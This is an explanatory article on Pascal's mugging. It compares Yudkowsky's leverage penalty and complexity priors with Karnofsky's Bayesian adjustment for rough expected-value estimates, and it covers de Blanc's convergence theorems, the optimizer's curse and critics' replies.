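# Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle" and Karnofsky's case for discounting expected-value estimates

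## The problem both posts address: tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else in an expected-value calculation. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because heaven, if it exists, is infinitely good. In the mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and promises or threatens something finite but large enough to make paying seem like the better bet.

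Two blog posts offered answers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in its post *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that donors should give a rough estimate of a charity's impact less weight than a well-grounded one, and that anyone who did so would turn the mugger down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had named the problem, returned to it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he wanted a rule sound enough to program into an AI.

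### Expected value and evidence

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can pay for either a treatment that is certain to save one life or a research project with a 10 percent chance of saving 30 lives and otherwise saving nobody. The project's expected value is 0.1 × 30 = 3 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value picks the project. The same donor would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 30 billion lives to either option, because its expected value is 30 lives. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) compares saving one life for certain with a tiny probability of infinitely many blissful lives, which has the higher expected value however small the probability is.

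The probabilities have to come from somewhere. A prior is the probability a person assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence: how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's theorem connects them, most simply in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

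Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin. Any exact sequence of heads and tails in 20 flips has a prior probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 would bring the odds of a particular sequence up to about even, but someone who has just watched the coin land and written down the results is much surer than that. They are very unlikely to misread some other sequence as exactly this one, so the likelihood ratio is far above a million. If it were a billion to one, the odds would end up near 1,000 to 1 in favour. A minute of ordinary observation is therefore enough to overcome a million-to-one prior.

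### The complexity penalty

Claims about the structure of the universe don't have obvious priors the way coin flips do. For these claims, Yudkowsky starts from the complexity penalty, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits therefore reduce the prior by a factor of 1,048,576, the same factor as for the coin sequence. The relevant length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates what the hypothesis describes. The length of an English description is a poor guide to it. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulated Thor's entire mind would be longer than one that simulated Maxwell's equations, so the physics gets the higher prior.

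The complexity penalty does not depend on the size of the thing described. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compared the universe to the Mandelbrot set, a fractal of endless detail defined by a very simple equation. If size lowered a prior the way complexity does, no theory of physics could ever become credible, because the universe is so large. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which introduced the thought experiment, raises the possibility of penalising computations that need a lot of time or memory. Yudkowsky doubted this approach because a reasoner with that prior might conclude that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less space to compute.

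So a short description can specify an immense world. Knuth's up-arrow notation is a compact way to write the numbers involved. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3³) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A very small program can define that number. A googolplex, which is 10 raised to the power of a googol (10¹⁰⁰), is much smaller than 3↑↑↑3, but it has more digits than there are atoms within range of our telescopes (about 10⁸⁰).

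### The mugger's offer

In the 2007 story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. He is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the machine outside it. Yudkowsky's 2013 version replaces the threat with an offer and uses a smaller number. A self-described "Matrix Lord" says he will save a googolplex lives for five dollars.

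An obvious reply is that the story is complicated. A full description would have to include the laws of the universe outside ours, the stranger's powers and the stranger's reasons for making the offer. If all this takes b bits, its prior is 1 in 2ᵇ, and an offer of N lives has an expected value of N/2ᵇ. How many bits the reply needs depends on N:

| Lives at stake | Description length at which the expected value falls to one life |
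|---|---|
| 3↑↑3, about 7.6 × 10¹² | about 43 bits |
| a quintillion, 10¹⁸ | about 60 bits |
| a googol, 10¹⁰⁰ | about 332 bits |
| a googolplex, 10^(10¹⁰⁰) | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

Yudkowsky thinks the reply works for a googol lives, because the Matrix Lord story plausibly takes more than 332 bits. It fails for a googolplex, because the story would need at least a hundred billion billion times as many bits as there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody can seriously claim it is that long. Going from a googol to a googolplex adds only a handful of symbols to the description, so the mugger can raise the stakes with almost no added complexity.

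Another reply is that the possibilities cancel out, because the stranger might instead kill the people if paid. Yudkowsky accepts a similar argument against Pascal's original wager, since for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and infinite payoffs are all the same size. Finite payoffs, however, cancel only when the probabilities match. One reader of the 2007 post objected that paying could just as easily cost lives as save them, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a very slight tendency of that kind decides the matter. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, nevertheless defend a "many muggers" reply modelled on the many-gods objection and argue that it is consistent with classical decision theory. Such a reply has to show that the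 rival possibilities at least match the mugger's offer, not just that strange events could go either way.

### Why the sum does not converge

The problem arises even without a mugger. A reasoner who gives every hypothesis some probability already considers hypotheses in which the slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people. Their probabilities may be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, but their stakes are large enough to outweigh every ordinary consideration. Less probable hypotheses involving 3↑↑5 people then outweigh those, and so on without end. Yudkowsky regards this as the real problem and the mugger as an illustration of it. The expected value of any action becomes an infinite sum that may not converge.

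Ordinary prediction does not have this problem. To find the probability of rain, a reasoner multiplies the probability of rain under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight and adds up the results. No hypothesis can give rain a probability above 1, so the contributions shrink along with the weights and the sum converges. Payoffs have no upper limit, so their contributions can grow even as the weights shrink. If the nth hypothesis has probability 1/2ⁿ and a payoff of 3ⁿ lives, the successive terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, growing without limit.

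The classic case of a divergent expectation is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. It pays 2ⁿ units with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every positive whole number n, so each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value and the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a one-half chance of receiving the gamble has the same infinite expected value as the gamble itself. Comparing expected values therefore gives no reason to prefer the certain gamble, although anyone should prefer it.

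Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed a variant of the puzzle with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that the problem is quite general. His paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis compatible with its observations. When the agent's utility function (the numerical scale on which it values outcomes) is computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly.

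The proofs compare how fast payoffs grow with how fast probabilities shrink. If all computer programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B grows so fast that it exceeds any computable function infinitely often. De Blanc assumes that the priors never fall below some computable function, which limits how quickly they can shrink. He then constructs a sequence of possible worlds whose payoffs grow as fast as B. For infinitely many of these worlds, the payoff is at least the reciprocal of the world's probability, so probability times payoff is at least 1 and the sum of these products cannot converge. More evidence would not help the agent, because every world in the sequence is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far.

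The 2009 theorem covers only agents that value their own perceptions. De Blanc suggests that this may be his most questionable assumption, since it is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. The mugger's victims are people the payer will never see, so Yudkowsky calls de Blanc's work similar to his own problem but different. The theorem still shows that the divergence is not peculiar to the mugger story.

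De Blanc's simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, but a bound can make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose the value of n happy people is 1 − 1/n². Ten happy people for certain are then worth 0.99, while a 90 percent chance of any number of happy people is worth less than 0.9. An agent with this utility function would choose ten happy people for certain over a 90 percent chance of a trillion. Other bounded functions are less extreme, and many decision theorists accept some bound, according to *Evaluating the Infinite*. Other theorists keep unbounded utilities and look for ways to rank gambles without giving them numerical expected values. Yudkowsky instead proposes changing the priors with a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of having vast influence.

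### Two meanings of "Pascal's mugging"

Philosophers met the problem in a milder form in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), which rewrote it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 days, compared with the one day the contents are worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

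Yudkowsky thinks a payoff of a quintillion is far too small to show the problem, because a complexity penalty of 60 bits cancels it and he would readily put the probability that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10¹⁸. To outweigh an exponential penalty, the mugger needs a number built with at least two exponentiations, such as a googolplex. Bostrom's Pascal arguably gets into trouble by naming a single probability for every possible promise before he hears how large the promise is. Pascal had been more careful about money, giving the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of honouring a modest repayment and a much lower chance of producing 20,000 livres, because he doubted that the man had so much.

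Karnofsky uses the term "Pascal's mugging" more broadly. For GiveWell, it means a claim of extravagant impact with "little to no evidence" behind it, and the label begins to apply when the claimed value of an action is wildly outside what life experience would lead one to expect. A claim can qualify without up-arrow notation or a divergent sum. Karnofsky criticizes what he calls explicit expected value (EEV), which ranks options by a rough calculated estimate without adjusting for how unreliable that estimate is. Among his examples are people who told GiveWell that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best ones, since "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead. He responds to such arguments with a Bayesian adjustment that gives less weight to less reliable estimates.

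Recent usage of "Pascal's mugging" is mostly closer to Karnofsky's. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) uses the term for any case where small probabilities of large value lead an expected-value maximiser to choices that seem absurd. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) applies it to the large number of very improbable, high-stakes hypotheses competing for attention. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a minute chance of affecting it.

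Yudkowsky complains that people go further and feel mugged as soon as a charity mentions high stakes, whatever the probability. He had described this pattern in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), using the example of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Someone hears that the payoff could be a thousand years of life, reasons that the argument would hold even if the probability were tiny, and ends up believing that it is tiny, though none of this reasoning is evidence about whether cryonics works.

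The difference matters most for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. The stakes are enormous, but the probabilities have to be argued case by case. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts risks of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 outside the problem and suggests that 10⁻¹⁰ might fall inside it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same point about the 10 percent or higher chances of extinction that people working on AI safety often give, and about its author's own guess of perhaps 1 percent. A commenter there replied that critics are instead thinking of the probability that the future will contain septillions of people at all, which shrinks as the risk of extinction grows. That reply works against anyone who needs those septillions to make the case, but not against someone who thinks a 1 percent chance of everyone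 now alive being killed is reason enough to act.

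## Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment: how much a rough estimate should count

Karnofsky objects to EEV because it takes rough estimates of expected value at face value, not because it maximises expected value. People who reason this way often admit that their figures are unreliable, but argue that this doesn't matter if the figures are as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replies that the calculation leaves out something the donor already knows about how much good actions usually do.

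Karnofsky's simplest example in the 2011 GiveWell post is a choice between a new restaurant, with 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one, with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, even though its average is lower. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. With those figures, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97 and the older one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 ≈ 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which keeps the new restaurant's score close to 3.66 but has little effect on the older one's because it has so many real reviews.

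The number ten is a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a higher number, and that lowering it had let obscure beers overtake well-known ones at the top of the list. The adjustment is even harder to make for charities, because nobody knows the average. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charitable spending, but has no figure for the average good done per dollar in any of these groups.

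EEV also rewards ignorance. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 would save two lives if spent on medical research. Under EEV, they should fund the research instead of saving the child. If most donors used EEV, charities would do best to advertise a high theoretical estimate and keep quiet about anything that might lower it.

### The formula

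Cost-effectiveness estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a more general adjustment. Amodei's version uses two normal distributions, or bell curves. One is the prior for how much good an action does, with mean m and standard deviation σ (the usual measure of spread). The other describes the estimate error: the calculated estimate x differs from the true value by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. Bayes's theorem combines them into a third bell curve. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared):

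adjusted value = (m/σ² + x/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

Karnofsky measures value in standard deviations of the prior, so m = 0 and σ = 1, and the formula simplifies to x/(1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 becomes about 9.9, so the donor can take it almost literally. With an error of 1 it becomes 5, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1.

Yudkowsky objected to the middle case in a comment on the GiveWell post. An answer of 5 is far from both the prior and the estimate, and he thought that anyone who got this result should suspect a mistake instead of averaging the two. The arithmetic supports his objection, because if the prior and the error are both right, an estimate of 10 or more with an error of 1 should occur less than once in a trillion tries. Another commenter answered that the example was only meant to illustrate the arithmetic. Even so, an accurate estimate far outside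 the prior is a reason to doubt the prior, and the formula can't account for that doubt. The objection doesn't apply to the case with an error of 10, because an estimate that rough could easily be 10 by chance.

### Why a bigger promise can be worth less

To apply the formula to the mugger's claim, Karnofsky sets the estimate error equal to X when someone claims that an action has value X and the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and falls as X grows further. For large X, it is just under 1/X.

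A donor who uses EEV might instead try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless, but would still value the action at 0.0001X, which is 100 when X is a million. Karnofsky's formula values the same claim at about a millionth. He finds this intuitive. In his view, a threat to harm one person should worry us more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people because it is much more believable.

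The decline depends on the error growing with the claim. With a fixed error s, the adjusted value is X/(1 + s²), which keeps rising in proportion to X however large s is. Karnofsky defended his assumption in a follow-up that November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. In the comments there, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. Halving the error only moves the peak, to a value of 1 at X = 2. The square root changes the shape of the curve:

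| Claimed value X | Error fixed at 10 | Error equal to √X | Error equal to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | just under 1 | 0.000001 |

These assumptions differ in how much evidence a claim provides. If the error is X, an estimate of X is only about 1.65 times as probable when the true value is X as when it is zero, however large X is. If the error is fixed at s, the likelihood ratio is e^(X²/2s²), so a bigger promise is far stronger evidence than a small one. That might be true of a careful measurement, but it makes no sense for a stranger's promise.

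Karnofsky's own justification is that a rough calculation should have about the same chance of being completely wrong however high its result. Under his assumption, that chance (of the right figure being zero or less) is always 16 percent. If he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed he had made a mistake. Research outside charity evaluation gives this some support. In a forum discussion of *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a commenter cited Denrell and Liu (2012), who found that the top performers are not the most impressive ones when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability.

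Karnofsky conceded that good done, measured in lives saved, doesn't follow a bell curve. He thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was much easier to defend and led to the same conclusions. The formula then applies to the logarithms, and the action's expected value is e^(μ + v/2), where μ and v are the mean and variance of the adjusted logarithm. If the logarithm has a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X has a log error of 1 however large X is, the adjusted logarithm has mean ½ ln X and variance ½. The expected value is then e^(1/4) × √X, or about 1.28√X. This grows more slowly than the claim but without limit, so a claim of a googol would still be worth about 10⁵⁰.

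In 2013 Karnofsky wrote that he had redone his analysis with log-normal distributions, using the correct expected value, and that the picture hadn't changed much. That is true if the log error also grows with the claim. When the log error equals ln X, the expected value peaks at about 2.2, where X is about 5, and then falls back towards 1.65, the prior's average. A fixed log error of 1 would mean that the mugger's figure is usually right to within a factor of about three, which nobody would accept. So the log-normal version can also justify refusing the mugger, but only with the same kind of assumption about the error.

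### Independent evidence and informal judgement

The GiveWell follow-up was mainly about what justifies a donor in believing a high estimate. Suppose n independent estimates of the same charity all equal X, each with an error of X. Their combined error is X/√n, and the adjusted value becomes nX/(n + X²), which peaks at √n/2 when X = √n. The maximum rises from 0.5 with one estimate to 1 with four and 5 with a hundred. When information is poor, a donor therefore gains more from further checks than from finding a charity with a higher estimate.

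Formal estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and simplifying assumptions. Karnofsky preferred to look at a charity from different angles and find places where its story could turn out to be false, which he compared to investigative journalism. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a long reply that MIRI funded, Steven Kaas adds that the strength of the evidence matters, not the number of sources. Two observations that each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1 count as much as one that favours it by 4 to 1. And if every check concerns the same step of an argument, the other steps stay as uncertain as before.

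Karnofsky did not want donors to run the formula on real charities. He thought his mind drew on far more experience than he could list and justify, so writing down an explicit prior could make his judgement worse. He admitted that gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. To guard against this, he proposed presenting intuitions as intuitions and letting other people criticise them. He also used rules of thumb, such as demanding more evidence when someone asks more of him, and being wary of thinly supported arguments that defy common sense.

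A former GiveWell analyst criticised this position in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), arguing that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, even if they can't justify it. To the analyst, Karnofsky's reluctance to do so suggested that his intuitions aren't priors. The analyst agreed with much of his advice but thought it was ordinary critical thinking, and that the word "Bayesian" made it seem more mathematically rigorous than it was. This is a fair complaint about the label, and it also means that the X/(X² + 1) curve illustrates Karnofsky's view but can't prove it, as he said himself.

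### Do thin tails rule out too much?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, criticized the normal prior in the comments on the GiveWell follow-up. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. But a normal distribution has thin tails, so the chance of a charity being more than 4 standard deviations above average is about 1 in 30,000, and the chance of it being more than 7 above is about 1 in 800 billion. Someone who held this prior could never accept that one charity was 100 times as good as another already in the top tenth, because error or fraud would always be a more likely explanation. They would have to deny, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than usual.

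Shulman's other objection, the "Charity Doomsday Argument", applies to log-normal priors as well. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, then some past projects did an immense amount of good for their cost. One example is the search for large asteroids, which found and tracked 90 percent of those as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year. But under the prior, projects that cost-effective practically don't exist. It follows that humanity has no such future, and nobody should be able to conclude that just by thinking about charities.

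Karnofsky stopped defending the normal distribution as a literal description but kept his conclusion. He answered that all models are simplifications and that nobody had offered a better one that led to a different conclusion. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. A rough claim barely changes the prior, so the possibility of an impact around X adds roughly X times its prior probability to the expected value. If the probability falls faster than X rises, this product shrinks as X grows, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Karnofsky expected most power laws to meet this condition, even though their tails are much heavier than a normal distribution's.

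Kaas shows that a prior can pass Karnofsky's test and still count only slightly against large claims. In Kaas's example, the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars, X, follows a Pareto distribution (a type of power law) with a minimum of 10, so the probability of exceeding X is (X/10)^(−1.5). A claim that international aid saves 1,000 lives then has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and a claim that existential-risk work saves 100,000 has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. This prior passes the test, since a claim 100 times as large is 1,000 times less probable. But multiplying each claim by its prior gives 1 life for the aid and 0.1 for the existential-risk work, so evidence for the second claim only has to be ten times as strong to make up the difference. Kaas adds that most of the million charities in such a prior aren't trying to have an extreme impact, so knowing what a charity works on already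 rules out most of the others.

Complexity priors fail the test, because a short program can specify an enormous number. Karnofsky rejected them because they are vulnerable to muggers. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that we can't choose one on the grounds that it leads to sensible decisions. A bounded utility function would avoid the problem, but Karnofsky thought it right to pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, provided the calculation is well supported. He therefore has to rely on the prior to avoid the problem, and a general sense that extravagant claims fail seems too weak to settle how fast the prior's tail falls at 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

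### What the prior is about

In a comment on Kaas's post, Karnofsky denied that his view made any particular event extremely improbable. His prior concerned how good an action is compared with other actions. Suppose someone calculates that action A has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, while action B has a 50 percent chance of saving one. A looks better by a factor of 2 × 10²⁰. The calculation could be wrong about A's chances, but it could also omit B's later effects, since the people B helps may go on to help others and have a tiny influence on humanity's future.

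Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had discussed the issue with Karnofsky, used this point against the doomsday argument. If ordinary good works also affect the distant future, humanity can have a great future without any project being astronomically better than the rest. Beckstead also suggested that the prior should apply to the good a donor could reasonably have expected at the time. A past triumph would then not refute the prior, just as one soaring share price does not refute the theory that markets price shares sensibly. This suggestion weakens the examples that depend on hindsight, but it is less effective against the example of vaccination, where the evidence is available before the donor gives.

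Karnofsky also rejected the idea that evidence cannot overcome a tiny prior. If someone announces that they will pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, a listener must give at least some of the numbers a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. Yet when the person reports having picked one of these, the listener thinks it more likely than not that they did. As with the coin flips, a person who was lying or mistaken would almost never name that exact number. A false promise to save a googol lives is easy to make, so the mugger's statement is much weaker evidence.

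### Counting the same doubt twice

Kaas also worried about the estimates themselves. The formula assumes that an estimate is a raw measurement with no prior mixed in, but people who produce estimates often tone down results that look too good. Suppose an analyst with Karnofsky's prior starts from a raw figure of 10 with an error of 1, adjusts it and reports 5. A donor with the same prior who mistakes the 5 for a raw figure with an error of 1 will cut it to 2.5, when they should have accepted the 5.

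Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended discounting twice for the same reason. Some doubts belong in the calculation, such as knowing that only a tenth of similar studies hold up when repeated, and others belong in the final judgement, such as a general suspicion of any result that makes one option look better than all the rest. The two are hard to keep apart in practice. GiveWell multiplies the effect found in a deworming study by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal writes that adding a further correction would be a mistake, because the 0.13 already allows for a lucky result.

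### The optimizer's curse

The further correction titotal had in mind is for the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler named in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated, because choosing the highest favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook example in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have a standard error of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth about 0.85 when there are three options and about 2 when there are 30.

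Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior before choosing, which for normal distributions gives Amodei's formula. titotal tested it by simulating 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. The true effects of both groups came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, but the estimates' errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-studied charities and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93 percent of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. The formula multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With this adjustment, the simulated donor chose a well-studied charity 90 percent of the time and saved more lives on average.

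This is good support for Karnofsky's advice to prefer well-grounded estimates, but it depends on both groups having the same spread of true effects. If the true effects of speculative charities also varied four times as widely, their multiplier would be 0.8 as well. Nobody observes the true effects directly, so a donor applying the correction has to guess their spread, which brings back the disagreement over tails.

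In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a dialogue that continues Bostrom's story, Russell (2022) examines whether the curse justifies refusing a mugger. Pascal's friend Arnauld urges him to plan for mistakes in judging how honest a mugger is. In the first model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. His guesses carry no information, so he should always use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger promises enough that, by Pascal's guess, the offer's expected value is 1.5 times that of his wallet. If Pascal guessed 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If he guessed 10⁻²⁰, the mugger had to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal therefore plans to pay only the muggers who seem less trustworthy.

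Russell then assumes that Pascal's guesses carry some information but can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The correction for over-optimism can now be larger, but it is always finite, so Pascal still hands his wallet to a mugger who promises enough. Surprisingly low guesses still need scaling up. The result differs from Karnofsky's because Pascal's errors concern the mugger's honesty and don't grow with the size of the prize. Expecting to be over-optimistic is therefore a reason to turn down many long shots, but it justifies refusing every possible mugger only if promises also become less believable at least as fast as they grow.

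## Yudkowsky's leverage penalty: a lower prior for claims of vast influence

Yudkowsky answers the mugger with a leverage penalty, which sets the prior probability of being able to affect N people at roughly 1/N. An unsupported offer to save a googolplex lives therefore has an expected value of only about one life. Much of *Pascal's Muggle* is about what happens to someone who holds such a prior rigidly. In the Harry Potter books, a "Muggle" is a person without magic.

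In the story, the Muggle refuses to pay five dollars to save a googolplex lives. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes containing tiny galaxies, and the sky tears open to show him at a console with a green button that will save everyone. People on the next street scream, so they can apparently see it too. The Muggle now accepts that the man could be a Matrix Lord, but remains certain that he won't save a googolplex people. Watching 100 coin flips can overcome a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than a googol bits of evidence, and no human experience contains that many. Even the chance that the Muggle's neurons rearranged themselves at random to fake the scene is higher than one in a googolplex.

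A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so the equations imply that people alive today can affect a googolplex lives. The Muggle therefore rejects the equations. The colleague wonders whether her actions have almost no effect on that future. But only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. A ten-trillionth of a googolplex is still far more people than the Muggle will believe she can affect.

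### Hanson's argument for the penalty

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that the penalty is justified because few people can be in a position to control the fates of many others, a reason that doesn't depend on wanting to refuse muggers. Yudkowsky makes this more exact by assuming that at most 10 people can be responsible for any one event, and that at most 10 such events can settle a person's fate, so at most 100 people control anyone's fate. Suppose a universe contains M people, K of whom each control the fates of X people. This makes K × X cases of one person controlling another's fate, and there can be at most 100 × M such cases. So K/M, the chance that a randomly chosen person has this much control, is at most 100/X.

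The same count works for any finite network of causes and effects, whether or not its parts are people. For infinite networks, Yudkowsky suggests that the problem may be infinity itself.

Hanson's argument limits how likely a person is to have vast influence, but it doesn't limit how large the universe can be. Anyone who believes they have vast influence must also believe that their experiences are at least as rare as such influence is. People on Earth can meet this condition in a universe of the size we observe, but nobody's experiences are distinctive enough to pick out one person in a googolplex. Among that many people, far more would hallucinate the scene in the alley than would live through it. The Muggle could therefore accept the dark-energy equations, but would have to doubt that the googolplex people depend on anyone at the institute.

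### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Yudkowsky later realised that even a person with this prior would pay once the sky opened. Suppose the mugger offers to save N lives, where N is 3↑↑↑3. The prior is 1/N. That morning, the person would have put the chance of seeing the sky tear open at less than one in a billion, so Yudkowsky takes the likelihood ratio to be at least a billion to one. The probability rises to about 10⁹/N, and the expected value of paying is

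(10⁹/N) × N = 10⁹ lives

The answer would be the same if the mugger had offered 3↑↑↑4 lives. As long as N is much larger than the likelihood ratio, the value of the offer depends only on the strength of the evidence. With a smaller N, the evidence can make it almost certain that the offer is genuine, so a believable promise to save 1,000 people is worth about 1,000 lives.

Yudkowsky found this less stupid than the Muggle's behaviour, but suspiciously clever. The person hands over the money while maintaining that the chance of it doing any good is about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. No lifetime of experience could raise that chance to a noticeable level. Yudkowsky puts the greatest possible likelihood ratio at 10^(10²⁶), assuming a megabit of sensory data per second for a century and an error rate of at least one in a trillion per bit. (Those figures actually give about 10^(4 × 10¹⁶), so his limit is generous.)

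Alex Mennen, a contributor to LessWrong, where the post appeared, made this worry more concrete in December 2017. Suppose that the mugger, after opening the sky, adds that if he is telling the truth, some other surprising claim is also true. A third party then offers a bet on that claim. Most people would think they had learned something useful and might take the bet at good odds. Someone who really believed the probability that the mugger was telling the truth was 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 would ignore what he had said.

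### "You turned into a cat"

Yudkowsky thinks that if he saw the sky open, he would stare and say, "You turned into a cat," a line from his Harry Potter fan fiction, in which Harry watches a teacher do this and realises that his understanding of physics must be wrong. Yudkowsky would pay the five dollars and reconsider the prior. If he had given something a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence favouring it by 10¹⁰ to 1, he would not settle on a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, because a person with well-calibrated priors should practically never see such strong evidence for something so improbable. Either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the prior was a mistake.

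The mugger tries to exploit this answer. He argues that if Yudkowsky would take him seriously after seeing evidence of at most 10^(10²⁶) to 1, Yudkowsky must already give his claim a probability of at least 1 in 10^(10²⁶). With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that is easily high enough to justify paying him. Yudkowsky admits that refusing to pay is incoherent, but thinks a reasoner with limited computing power can't avoid some incoherence. For example, someone might give a mathematical theorem a 50 percent chance of being true, then see a plausible lemma that implies it and give the theorem and lemma together a 90 percent chance. Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, but the person hadn't thought of the lemma before. In the same way, Yudkowsky says, the mugger has to show him the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

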